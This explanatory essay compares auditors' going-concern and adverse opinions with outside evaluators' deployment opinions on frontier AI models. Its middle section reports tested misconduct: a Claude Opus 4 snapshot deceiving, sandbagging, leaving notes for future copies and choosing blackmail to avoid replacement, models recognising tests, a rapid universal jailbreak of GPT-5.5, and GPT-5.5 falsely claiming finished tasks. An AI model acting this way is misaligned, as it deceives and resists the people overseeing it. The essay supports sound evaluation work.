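# Independent Evaluators and Adverse Opinions on AI Deployment: Evidence from Auditing and the Design of Attestations

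## What is an adverse deployment opinion?

An adverse deployment opinion is an evaluator's stated conclusion that a developer should not deploy an AI model, or should not deploy it under the proposed conditions. The developer is the company that builds the model and decides whether to deploy it to customers and the public (external deployment) or among its own staff and systems (internal deployment). The evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Usually, the developer wants to release a model, and the evaluator, after examining it for some weeks, must say whether the developer should deploy it, answering yes, no, or that it cannot tell.

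An evaluator's opinion goes first to the developer, the party least likely to welcome an adverse one. Usually the developer has also chosen the evaluator, controls what it can see and has some say over what it may publish. Financial auditors have long faced a similar conflict. A company pays the firm that checks its accounts, and that firm sometimes has to tell investors that the company may not survive the year. Accounting researchers have spent decades measuring how often such warnings come true, what effects they have and how clients react, whereas outside evaluation of AI models is young and has so far produced few adverse opinions to study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, calls financial auditing perhaps the richest source of analogies for the field, referring to its failures (Enron, Wirecard)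 as much as its methods.

### What an opinion adds to a score

If an evaluator gives a model a hundred hacking exercises and the model solves forty, that is a test result. A risk assessment is an estimate of the risk that remains with the developer's safeguards in place, including how likely someone is to use the model to break into an important system and how bad the damage would be. A recommendation is advice on what to do, such as holding the release until the filter on hacking requests works. In 2025, Apollo Research, a London evaluator, recommended against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An attestation is a signed conclusion on whether a stated claim holds, such as the claim that the model cannot take over a company's network without expert help. It includes a description of the work done and its limits.

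People in the field use these words loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" only for checking whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" for either. They define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards.

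Readers cannot tell from a score of forty out of a hundred whether forty is too many, how hard the evaluator tried to draw the ability out, whether the filters were on, or which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training) was tested. To give an opinion, an evaluator has to pick a standard, judge whether the evidence is good enough to apply it, and sign the answer. Because the evaluator can make mistakes in choosing the standard or judging the evidence, an opinion can be wrong even when all the scores it relies on are correct.

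The standard for an adverse deployment opinion is hard to settle. An auditor checks accounts against accounting rules, while an AI evaluator may have the developer's own safety policy, some law and a body of informal good practice. Brundage and colleagues want audits to draw on all three. They point out that verifying a developer's claims is worth little if the claims are trivial, as when a company states only that it thought about safety before deployment.

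An evaluator's confidence in its opinion is separate from whether the opinion is favourable. Brundage and colleagues grade confidence on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 takes from a few weeks to a few months and relies on testing the model through its programming interface and on limited inside information. They regarded it as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. Level 2 takes months, draws on internal documents and interviews across the company, and corresponds in their scheme to the "reasonable assurance" that a financial audit gives. At Level 4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the developer, which they judged not yet feasible. They note that an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Their own examples are mostly favourable because they expect the developer to have a chance to fix problems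 before the result is published. That arrangement is sensible, but under it adverse opinions would be published mainly when the developer had failed to fix the problems or had declined to try.

### The auditor's scale

Auditors have standard terms for yes, no and cannot tell. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that auditors in many countries follow, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes those for audits of public companies in the United States. The two boards use nearly the same scale of opinions.

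The usual result is an unmodified opinion, which Americans call unqualified. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101* the auditor gives it on concluding that the accounts, taken as a whole, present the company's position fairly "in all material respects", material meaning large enough to matter to someone who relies on them. For anything less, the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* provides a choice of three:

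- A **qualified opinion** accepts the accounts except for some matter that is material but contained.
- An **adverse opinion** rejects them. The auditor has the evidence and concludes that the errors are both material and pervasive: they run through the accounts, make up a large part of them, or go to something a reader must know to understand them.
- A **disclaimer of opinion** is a refusal to conclude. The auditor could not get the evidence, and whatever lies undetected could be both material and pervasive.

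In the hacking example, an evaluator giving a qualified opinion might accept the developer's claim except for requests in languages that the filter does not cover. An evaluator giving an adverse opinion would reject the claim. An evaluator would disclaim an opinion if the developer had refused to let it test the version planned for release.

That refusal is a scope limitation, a restriction on access, time or subject that prevents a full conclusion. Under ISA 705, an auditor asks management to lift any serious restriction it has imposed. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none, and the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor resigns where the law and timing permit, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The American rule, in the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, is simpler. The auditor should ordinarily disclaim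 an opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit.

Two further American rules prevent auditors from misusing disclaimers. An auditor who has found material departures from the accounting rules may not disclaim an opinion to avoid reporting them. And an auditor who disclaims because of limited access should not list the procedures that were completed, since, as the PCAOB puts it, doing so "may tend to overshadow the disclaimer". An AI evaluator would break this second rule if it described twenty completed tests at length and mentioned in the last paragraph that the developer had not allowed the most important test.

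### Where the going-concern opinion fits

Accountants prepare a company's accounts on the assumption that it is a going concern, meaning it will stay in business and pay its debts in the normal way. A going-concern opinion is an audit report in which the auditor states substantial doubt about that assumption over roughly the next year. It is the closest thing in auditing to a warning against deployment, but it is usually not an adverse opinion in the technical sense, because the auditor accepts the accounts and adds a paragraph about the doubt.

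The American rules on going concern are in the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, whose text dates from the late 1980s. The auditor first considers whether anything found in the ordinary course of the audit, such as repeated losses, a defaulted loan or a lost licence, points to substantial doubt that the company can continue as a going concern. The auditor does not have to design procedures just to look for such doubt. If something does point to it, the auditor examines management's plans to sell assets, borrow, cut spending or raise capital, and assesses whether they are likely to work. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph directly after the opinion. In the model wording, the company's losses and its shortage of capital "raise substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern". The auditor must use the words "substantial doubt" and "going concern", or something very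 close, and may not make the doubt conditional. The standard expressly prohibits writing, for example, that there is substantial doubt unless the company finds new finance. Going-concern doubt leads to a qualified or adverse opinion only if the company's notes fail to disclose the problem adequately.

Normally, then, the company has already admitted the problem in its notes, and the auditor confirms it. In an adverse deployment opinion, the evaluator contradicts the client by saying that it should not release the model it proposes to release. This probably makes the opinion harder to give than the warning that most of the audit research is based on. The ban on conditional wording can carry over to deployment opinions, because an evaluator who objects to release with the present filters, but would accept it with better ones, can still state an unconditional conclusion about the release the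 developer has proposed.

The IAASB has rewritten its equivalent standard, ISA 570, citing a run of corporate failures that had raised questions about what auditors are responsible for (IAASB, 2025). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), the local edition of the new text, uses "material uncertainty" as its key term for events or conditions likely and serious enough that, unless management's plans offset them, the company may be unable to pay its debts and carry on. Neither standard expresses the doubt as a number. The new text requires the auditor to search actively for threats and to identify them before taking management's remedies into account. AI evaluators follow the same order when they test a model with its safeguards switched off before asking how much the safeguards help.

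As in America, the opinion stays unmodified if the company properly discloses a material uncertainty, and becomes qualified or adverse if it does not. The opinion must be adverse if the company has used the going-concern assumption but the auditor judges that it is no longer appropriate.

The one-year look-ahead period starts on different dates for auditors and managers, and under different standards. For example, if a company approves and issues its accounts for calendar 2027 on 15 March 2028, an American auditor looks no further than 31 December 2028, one year after the date of the accounts but only nine and a half months after they are issued. American managers must make their own assessment for a year from the date of issue, to March 2029, according to *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* (2020), a guide from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body. Under the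 revised ISA 570, the auditor asks management to cover at least twelve months from approval, which also means to at least March 2029. If management refuses, the auditor discusses the refusal with management and, where appropriate, the board, and then decides how it affects the audit.

The revised standard applies to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so a company whose financial year is the calendar year will first come under it for 2027, in the audit report signed in early 2028. Until then the older version applies, which counts the twelve months from the date of the accounts, according to the trade blog Ciferi. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reported in May that Britain's audit regulator had published final revisions to its own going-concern standard. The American standard, AS 2415, has not changed yet. In November 2026 the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking,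 and Related Activities* listed targeted amendments to it, and possible alignment with the new ISA 570, as a project that staff were still planning.

The two regimes also differ in what the auditor must write when there is no doubt to report. If an American report has no going-concern paragraph, the auditor has stated no doubt about the company's survival, but the PCAOB warns readers not to take this as assurance that the company will survive. Under the revised ISA 570, the auditor must include a going-concern section even then, stating that the audit identified no material uncertainty and that this is not a guarantee. For AI models, Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published safety reports sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms or without naming them. A reader who finds no objection in such a report cannot tell whether the evaluator had none, was never asked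 for a conclusion, or could not publish one.

### Errors, capture and shopping

When an auditor states substantial doubt about a company's survival and the company trades on for years, the warning is a type I error, or false alarm. When an auditor gives no such warning and the company goes bankrupt within the year, the omission is a type II error, or missed failure. Both terms describe outcomes, so an auditor can make either error without having judged badly. An auditor who warns whenever the true chance of failure is two in five will raise more false alarms than correct ones, but may still be right to warn. The PCAOB likewise holds that a client's collapse within the year does not in itself show that the auditor's work was inadequate.

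A warning may also help cause the failure, for instance if the furniture chain's lenders read the report and call in their loans. The part of the link between warnings and failures that arises this way is called the inducement effect. It makes a false alarm look like an accurate forecast.

Client capture occurs when an evaluator's judgement bends towards the interests of the party that pays it, appoints it or gives it access. For example, an evaluator might change "unsafe" to "needs further work" in the final draft because it hopes to test the developer's next model. Opinion shopping is choosing or replacing evaluators to get a more favourable opinion, as when a company learns that its auditor intends to state substantial doubt, sounds out other firms and hires one that will leave the statement out. This can happen without client capture, because honest auditors disagree about hard cases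 and a client that hears their views before choosing can hire the one with the most favourable view. Rules on fees and conflicts of interest do little to prevent this kind of shopping, which is perhaps why Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement to address it, as well as disclosure of financial ties.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Financial audit | AI evaluation |
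|---|---|---|
| Client | A company that publishes accounts | A developer that wants to deploy a model |
| Engagement | Regular audit under published standards | Tests or a review, usually under a private contract |
| Event predicted | The company cannot pay its debts and carry on | The model causes or enables serious harm |
| Time horizon | About a year | No agreed period |
| Who reads the opinion | Investors, lenders, regulators | The developer first, then whoever sees what it allows out |
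| Legal footing | Compulsory for public companies | Mostly voluntary |
| How one learns if it was right | The company fails or survives, in public | No agreed definition of the harm |

The law requires a public company to have an auditor, so a company that dislikes its auditor's opinion can look for another auditor but cannot go without one. An AI developer can usually go without an independent evaluator. Brundage and colleagues' survey of practice up to December 2025 describes participation as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and evaluators as dependent on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Contracts were written case by case and confidential, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that drew on inside information.

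What an AI evaluator assesses is also less stable than what a financial auditor assesses. Financial accounts describe a whole company at a fixed date, whereas an AI developer keeps many models and checkpoints at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator can be right about the flagship model while a riskier system is in use inside the company. Even for a single model, Brundage and colleagues estimate that a new tool, a looser filter or a change to its standing instructions can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

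The last row of the table matters most for applying the audit evidence to AI. Researchers can count auditors' false alarms and missed failures because bankruptcies leave public, dated records. For AI, Brundage and colleagues sort the relevant harms into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour of the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence. When they checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, the categories covered every case except those that did not involve a general-purpose frontier system and those where the harm was not judged very significant, such as invented citations in a textbook. If an evaluator advises against deployment without naming the harm, the version of the model and a period in which to expect trouble, no one can later score the opinion as a hit or a false alarm.

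## Has an outside evaluator advised against deploying an AI model?

An outside evaluator has done so at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the long safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists, thirty pages in, findings by Apollo Research, which had tested an early snapshot (checkpoint) of the model. The list ends with Apollo's advice not to deploy that snapshot, either inside the company or outside it. This is probably the clearest adverse deployment opinion yet published.

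### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its own safety assessment. Apollo specializes in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In these tests, the model gets a task at a fictional company, a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and an opportunity to reach its goal by deceiving or sabotaging someone. The tester counts how often the model takes that opportunity.

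Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot also attempted subversion more proactively than earlier models and sometimes kept up a lie under follow-up questions. Apollo saw it try to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. The snapshot could also deliberately do badly on a test after finding information that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. It was weaker than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models.

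Apollo based its advice on the model's conduct, an unusual ground, rather than on any particular damage it expected. It believed that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed, but found such high rates of deception in situations where deception was useful that it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". This standard is defensible, because a company has good reason to keep a habitually deceptive model out of its own systems before the model becomes more capable. But Apollo named no harm or time period in its published summary, so nobody could have checked later whether the opinion was right.

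Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Its own staff had seen much the same in this snapshot, and Anthropic called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning. It said one cause was that the snapshot was far too obedient to harmful system prompts. When testers told early versions to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, the models placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but it did not think the omission was the whole cause, and it had to change the training in several other ways.

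The explanation fits Apollo's tests fairly well. Most of them used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. A model that obeys harmful instructions too readily will do badly in such tests whether or not it tends to scheme on its own. Anthropic also pointed to toy details, such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co.", which make it hard to judge the absolute level of risk from the results. But it attributed the findings "largely but not entirely" to over-obedience. Repeating the tests after the fix could have measured how much of the behavior remained.

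Anthropic states that it has no results from Apollo's tests on the final Opus 4, and gives no reason. It relied instead on similar scenarios it explored with its own tools, including an automated audit in which an AI agent plays the user and tries to provoke misconduct. Based on this work, it believed the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use.

Its other evidence on the final model is mixed. In one test, a system prompt instructed the model to help an app sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. In another test, an invented company was about to replace the model, and the company's emails showed that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The testers left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and it chose blackmail in 84%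 of runs even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Anthropic found such extreme acts rare and hard to provoke in the final model, but more common than in earlier models.

Anthropic released that final version under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a stricter set of security measures and filters. It applied this standard because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a concern separate from Apollo's. The American and British government AI institutes jointly tested the new model before release for dangers from such weapons, hacking and autonomous capabilities. Anthropic names no outside tester who checked the final model for the deception that had led Apollo to object.

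A reader commenting on Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), an article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such advice and then not hire it again for the final model. The same reader liked the system card overall and thought developers that admit less were far worse. There are no results from Apollo on the final version, but it is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the company asked for a retest or whether the release date left time for one. Anthropic did work with Apollo again, giving it early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

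METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, took a partial second look in the autumn, months after release, while reviewing an Anthropic report on the danger that its models might sabotage the company's work or that of others. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR had permission to ask Apollo what it had seen in the early checkpoint, and that Anthropic supplied evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots and the steps taken against it. But METR checked Anthropic's argument using documents, written answers and interviews, and did not rerun Apollo's tests.

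Financial auditors regularly find errors in draft accounts, the company corrects them, and investors see only the clean opinion on the corrected version. Apollo's advice was like an auditor's comments on a draft, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing what an auditor's client would normally keep private. However, an auditor checks the corrected accounts before signing an opinion on them, and Apollo signed no opinion on the released model.

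### Agreement with reservations

In that review, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low but not negligible. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. METR itself did not advise Anthropic on whether to deploy the models, which customers were already using.

METR reached its conclusion by rating the reasoning and evidence for each claim, and its own agreement with it. It sorted its objections into minor issues, significant issues (which create real doubt about a claim but leave the main conclusion standing) and critical issues (which would probably overturn that conclusion). An earlier draft contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After both sides revised their documents, the published version contained 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues. One of the significant issues was that Opus 4 might recognise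 a test without any visible reasoning about it, which would make Anthropic's behavioural tests less reliable than the company supposed. Readers can see from this grading how far METR was from an adverse conclusion, and on which points.

Such a review depends heavily on what the client provides. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the model, and then wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed one of them by the time it published. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much effective computing power had grown from one model to the next. Anthropic at first reported that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning (such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing). When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not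 have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text under a confidentiality agreement before publication and changed nothing.

METR (2026) came to a similar view of Claude Opus 4.6 the following March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it called several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It also found some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer has no such evidence when it decides whether to release a model, so METR would have had a weaker case for agreeing if it had been asked a month earlier.

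### When the evaluator cannot tell

Apollo had tried to assess Opus 4.6 before its release but had given up, according to a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be under test, so Apollo did not think its behaviour could reveal much. Better experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. Apollo therefore declined to give a formal assessment and stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. This statement serves the same purpose as the auditors' rule against listing completed procedures in a disclaimer, which is to stop readers from relying on the reassuring preliminary result.

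Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, faced the same difficulty but chose to report its findings. It spent three working days looking for attempts by Opus 4.6 to sabotage AI safety research, found none, and set out its doubts alongside the result. The model mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for each of two earlier models. Yet when asked to identify which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% and 62% for the earlier models. A model is harder to assess if it can recognise a test but rarely mentions it. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model as well as for the snapshot, a step that was missing in the Opus 4 case.

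Time was also short in an earlier case, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its o3 model in April 2025. METR published a preliminary evaluation, which it said it had done in a relatively short time and with only simple software to let the model act. It warned that more effort might bring out higher performance. Because of this scope limitation, the scores are a lower bound on what o3 could do and cannot support a conclusion about what it could not do.

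### The dispute over GPT-5.5

A scope limitation led to a public dispute in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI wanted to offer the model widely, relying on filters and monitors to block dangerous hacking requests. According to OpenAI, the British institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards, which drew forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify the final setup because the version it was given had a configuration issue, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

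The institute also tested the capabilities that the safeguards had to contain. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access, though it noted that the simulation lacked the defensive tools that real networks often have.

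Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a newsletter article by Shakeel Hashim, objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the final safeguards worked, and that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. Hashim did not argue that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and granted that the updated safeguards might be robust. OpenAI reported that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from other outside testers' campaigns. Blocking those attacks shows only that the repairs worked on weaknesses people had already found. The institute had just shown how quickly an expert could find a new one, and only a fresh attempt on the final version could show whether that had changed.

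In OpenAI's account, the institute never advised against release. It reported a serious failure and later could not finish checking the repair. OpenAI did not have to wait for that check, whereas a public company would have, because it needs its auditor's report.

Other outside evaluators of GPT-5.5 also did not say clearly whether it should be deployed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. It did not systematically test whether users could get round the biological safeguards, and concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This leaves unclear whether SecureBio would have released the model. Apollo found no evidence that the risk of catastrophe through scheming was substantially higher than for the earlier models it had used for comparison.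 Auditors call a conclusion in this negative form limited assurance, and give it when they have done less work than a full audit requires.

Comparing a model with earlier ones is also a problem, because each model in a long series could pass as not much worse than the last. On most of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 was no more deceptive than its predecessors. But it lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% and 10% for two earlier models.

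### The cases on the auditor's scale

Only Apollo's advice on Opus 4 comes close to an auditor's adverse opinion.

| Outside conclusion | What the evaluator examined | Nearest term in auditing |
|---|---|---|
| METR on o3, April 2025 | The model, for a short time | Scope limitation, no opinion |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An early snapshot | Adverse opinion on a draft |
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Anthropic's risk report, with the models already in use | Unmodified opinion with comments |
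| Apollo on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Two checkpoints | Disclaimer |
| British institute on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A snapshot, with a later check on the final model | Limited assurance on one risk |
| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Anthropic's risk report, with the model already in use | Unmodified opinion with stronger reservations |
| British institute on GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, April 2026 | An earlier configuration | Adverse finding on that version, scope limitation on the final one |
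| SecureBio on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Two checkpoints | No opinion |
| Apollo on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A checkpoint close to the final model | Limited assurance, relative to earlier models |

Some of these labels are debatable. METR's 2026 review could also be called a qualified opinion, but an auditor qualifies an opinion over a material matter, and METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion despite the weak claims supporting it.

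### What one published case can tell

We cannot infer from a single clear case that evaluators rarely object, because nobody has published either the number of assessments or the share of adverse opinions that stay private. Suppose that evaluators have completed fifty assessments (an invented number) and that the public knows of one adverse opinion. Evaluators object 2% of the time if every adverse opinion becomes public, but 20% of the time if only one in ten does.

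An evaluator's objection could be kept from the public at several points. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5, a condition that applied to none of the other reports on its website. In 2026 METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report and let it approve which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but did not give it editorial control. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A reader commenting on the report pointed to a footnote which, by that reader's account, acknowledges that METR refrained from some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships, and that a company could have left the exercise at any time without the public knowing. METR stands by its conclusions,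 but any adverse findings about a company that left would have stayed private.

Another possible reason evaluators seldom object is that developers seldom propose to release a model that warrants an objection. METR, which saw unredacted material, twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This is evidence about those models, but not about models from developers that never invited an outside evaluator.

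The Opus 4 opinion was also unusually easy to publish. Anthropic's staff had already seen the problem, the company had an explanation and believed it had largely fixed the fault, and the opinion concerned a version that Anthropic did not release. It is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat an evaluator who objected to the finished model a few days before launch. GPT-5.5 is the nearest public example, but the evaluator in that case had been unable to finish its work.

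## How often are auditors' going-concern warnings right?

Unlike AI evaluators, auditors have given thousands of going-concern warnings, and researchers have compared them with what happened next. In the United States between 2000 and 2010, auditors had issued warnings for about three in five of the companies that went bankrupt within a year, but only about one warning in sixty was followed by a bankruptcy. Both figures come from the same data, so auditors can look fairly reliable or very unreliable depending on which one a critic quotes.

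### The American record, 2000 to 2010

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (2013), a research review by Carson, Fargher and colleagues, reports data on 88,359 company-years, counting a company once for each year it is in the sample. Auditors gave 14,055 warnings. They had warned in 60.10% of the 396 bankruptcies that occurred within a year of the audit. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures by subtraction.

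| | Bankrupt within a year | Not bankrupt within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 238 | 13,817 | 14,055 |
| No warning | 158 | 74,146 | 74,304 |
| Total | 396 | 87,963 | 88,359 |

One can calculate several different rates from these numbers:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many bankruptcies came without a warning? | 158 of 396 | 39.9% |
| How many companies that avoided bankruptcy had a warning? | 13,817 of 87,963 | 15.7% |
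| How many warnings came before no bankruptcy? | 13,817 of 14,055 | 98.3% |
| How many warned companies went bankrupt? | 238 of 14,055 | 1.69% |
| How many unwarned companies went bankrupt? | 158 of 74,304 | 0.21% |

Researchers use "type I error rate" for two different measures. Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018), in *An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms*, use it for the share of surviving companies that had received a warning, and give the usual figure as about 15%. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of American auditors, uses it for the share of warnings that were not followed by bankruptcy, and gives 90%. The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them does not show which study's auditors were more accurate.

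Bankruptcy is so rare that a figure near 98.3% was almost unavoidable with this many warnings. Even if the 14,055 warnings had included all 396 companies that went bankrupt, 97.2% of them would have gone to companies that survived. The same number of warnings issued at random would have included about 63 of the bankrupt companies, while the auditors' warnings included 238. A warned company was about eight times as likely to go bankrupt as an unwarned one.

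Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Auditors' reports matched the outcome in 84.2% of company-years, but an auditor who never issued a warning would have matched it in 99.6%. The same problem will affect AI evaluators if serious harm follows only a small share of deployments, because an evaluator who approved every model would then be right almost every time.

### Why other studies find more warnings that come true

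Many studies report that 10 to 20% of warned companies fail. *There's No Place Like Home* cites older research in which about 10% filed for bankruptcy within a year. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) puts the figure at 16.8% for 2,921 American companies that received their first going-concern opinion between 1999 and 2015. This is ten times the rate that Carson and colleagues found.

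Most of the gap comes from the number of warnings in the denominator. The 16.8% represents about 491 bankruptcies over 17 years, or 29 a year, among about 170 first warnings a year. The data from Carson and colleagues contain 22 bankruptcies a year among nearly 1,300 warnings a year. A struggling company that survives for six years with a warning in every audit report adds six false alarms to a count of company-years but only one to a count of first warnings. Such companies are common because auditors tend to repeat their warnings. But repetition cannot explain the whole gap. First warnings are a subset of all warnings, so they should not precede more bankruptcies than all warnings do. The two samples therefore probably also differ in the companies they cover or in how the researchers identified bankruptcies.

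Other studies include only companies already in financial distress, which also raises the share of warnings that come true. Suppose auditors warn 60% of the companies that will go bankrupt and 15.7% of the rest, as in the table. If 0.45% of all companies go bankrupt, as in that sample, 1.7% of the warned companies will go bankrupt. In a group where 5% go bankrupt, the share rises to about 17%, although the auditors are no better. In practice the rise would be smaller, because auditors also warn a larger share of the distressed companies that survive.

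The reasons auditors give for a warning also provide some indication of whether the client will go bankrupt. In the sample of first warnings, auditors cited poor profitability in 81% of cases and a shortage of cash in 56%. Clients of the largest audit firms were more likely to go bankrupt if the auditor had cited poor profitability, while clients of smaller firms were more likely to do so if the auditor had cited a shortage of cash or an inability to cover debts.

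These counts may also be out of date. Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns Twenty Year Review* shows that American going-concern opinions fell every year after 2008, from 3,358 that year to 1,686 for 2019. If auditors now save their warnings for worse cases, a larger share of the warnings should come true, but the fall could equally mean that fewer weak companies are listed.

### What counts as a failure, and by when

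If a study counts only bankruptcies within a year of the warning, a company that goes bankrupt after fourteen months is recorded as a false alarm. Nogler (1995), in *The Resolution of Auditor Going Concern Opinions*, avoided this cut-off by following 157 warned companies until their cases were resolved. A longer period turns some false alarms into correct warnings, but it also adds failures among companies that had no warning. Auditors' records therefore do not necessarily improve on both false alarms and missed failures.

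The choice of event matters as much as the choice of period. Under the American auditing standard, the doubt is about whether a company can pay its debts as they fall due without selling much of its assets outside the ordinary course of business, restructuring its debt, or changing its operations under outside pressure. Suppose an airline receives a warning and avoids bankruptcy because its lenders agree to take half of what it owes them. The auditor's doubt was justified, but the table counts the warning as a false alarm. The 98.3% figure therefore overstates how many warnings were unjustified, by an amount that can't be determined from bankruptcy records alone.

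A broad definition of failure causes the opposite problem. Hardies and colleagues studied 1,375 private Belgian companies, all showing some sign of financial stress, that ceased to exist within a year of their accounts between 2008 and 2013. The auditors of 69.3% of them had given no warning. But a company also ceases to exist when a buyer merges it into its own business, and few people would blame an auditor for failing to warn of that. When they repeated their comparison of auditors on the bankruptcies alone, Hardies and colleagues got similar results.

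In the Belgian data, auditors also relied heavily on what they had written the year before. They failed to warn in 5.3% of cases where the company already had a warning from the previous year, and in 87.4% of cases where it had none. They were much better at repeating a warning about a company in long decline than at giving a first one in time. An AI evaluator would more often have to give the first warning, because each new model arrives without a history.

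### Do warnings add to what investors already know?

A warning that often comes true is still of little use if anyone could have predicted the failure from the accounts. To test whether the auditor's warning adds information, researchers build a statistical model that predicts failure from public data, then check whether including the warning improves the predictions.

Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues (2020) tested how well warnings predict defaults, using American data from 1996 to 2015, in *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* Warnings alone predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios, such as debt compared with assets. That is a fairly good result for the auditors, since a warning is only a yes or no. Adding warnings to a model that already used both ratios and market data increased the number of predicted defaults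 by 4.4%. The researchers think warnings sum up a complicated set of conditions that the other predictors miss.

*Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) covers American companies from 1992 to 2018 and also controls for stock analysts' forecasts. With all of this held constant, a warned company was 20 to 56% more likely to go bankrupt than an unwarned one, and adding warnings raised the model's explanatory power by 12 to 18%. The samples and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but this gap in bankruptcy risk is far smaller than the eightfold difference in the raw table. Most of that eightfold difference probably reflects weaknesses that investors could see for themselves, and some of the rest may arise because the warning itself harms the company.

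Warnings helped most when few analysts followed a company or when the analysts' forecasts were poor. If the same is true of AI, an outside evaluator's opinion will help most with models that few others have been able to test, including any model a developer uses only internally.

### Which auditors are more accurate?

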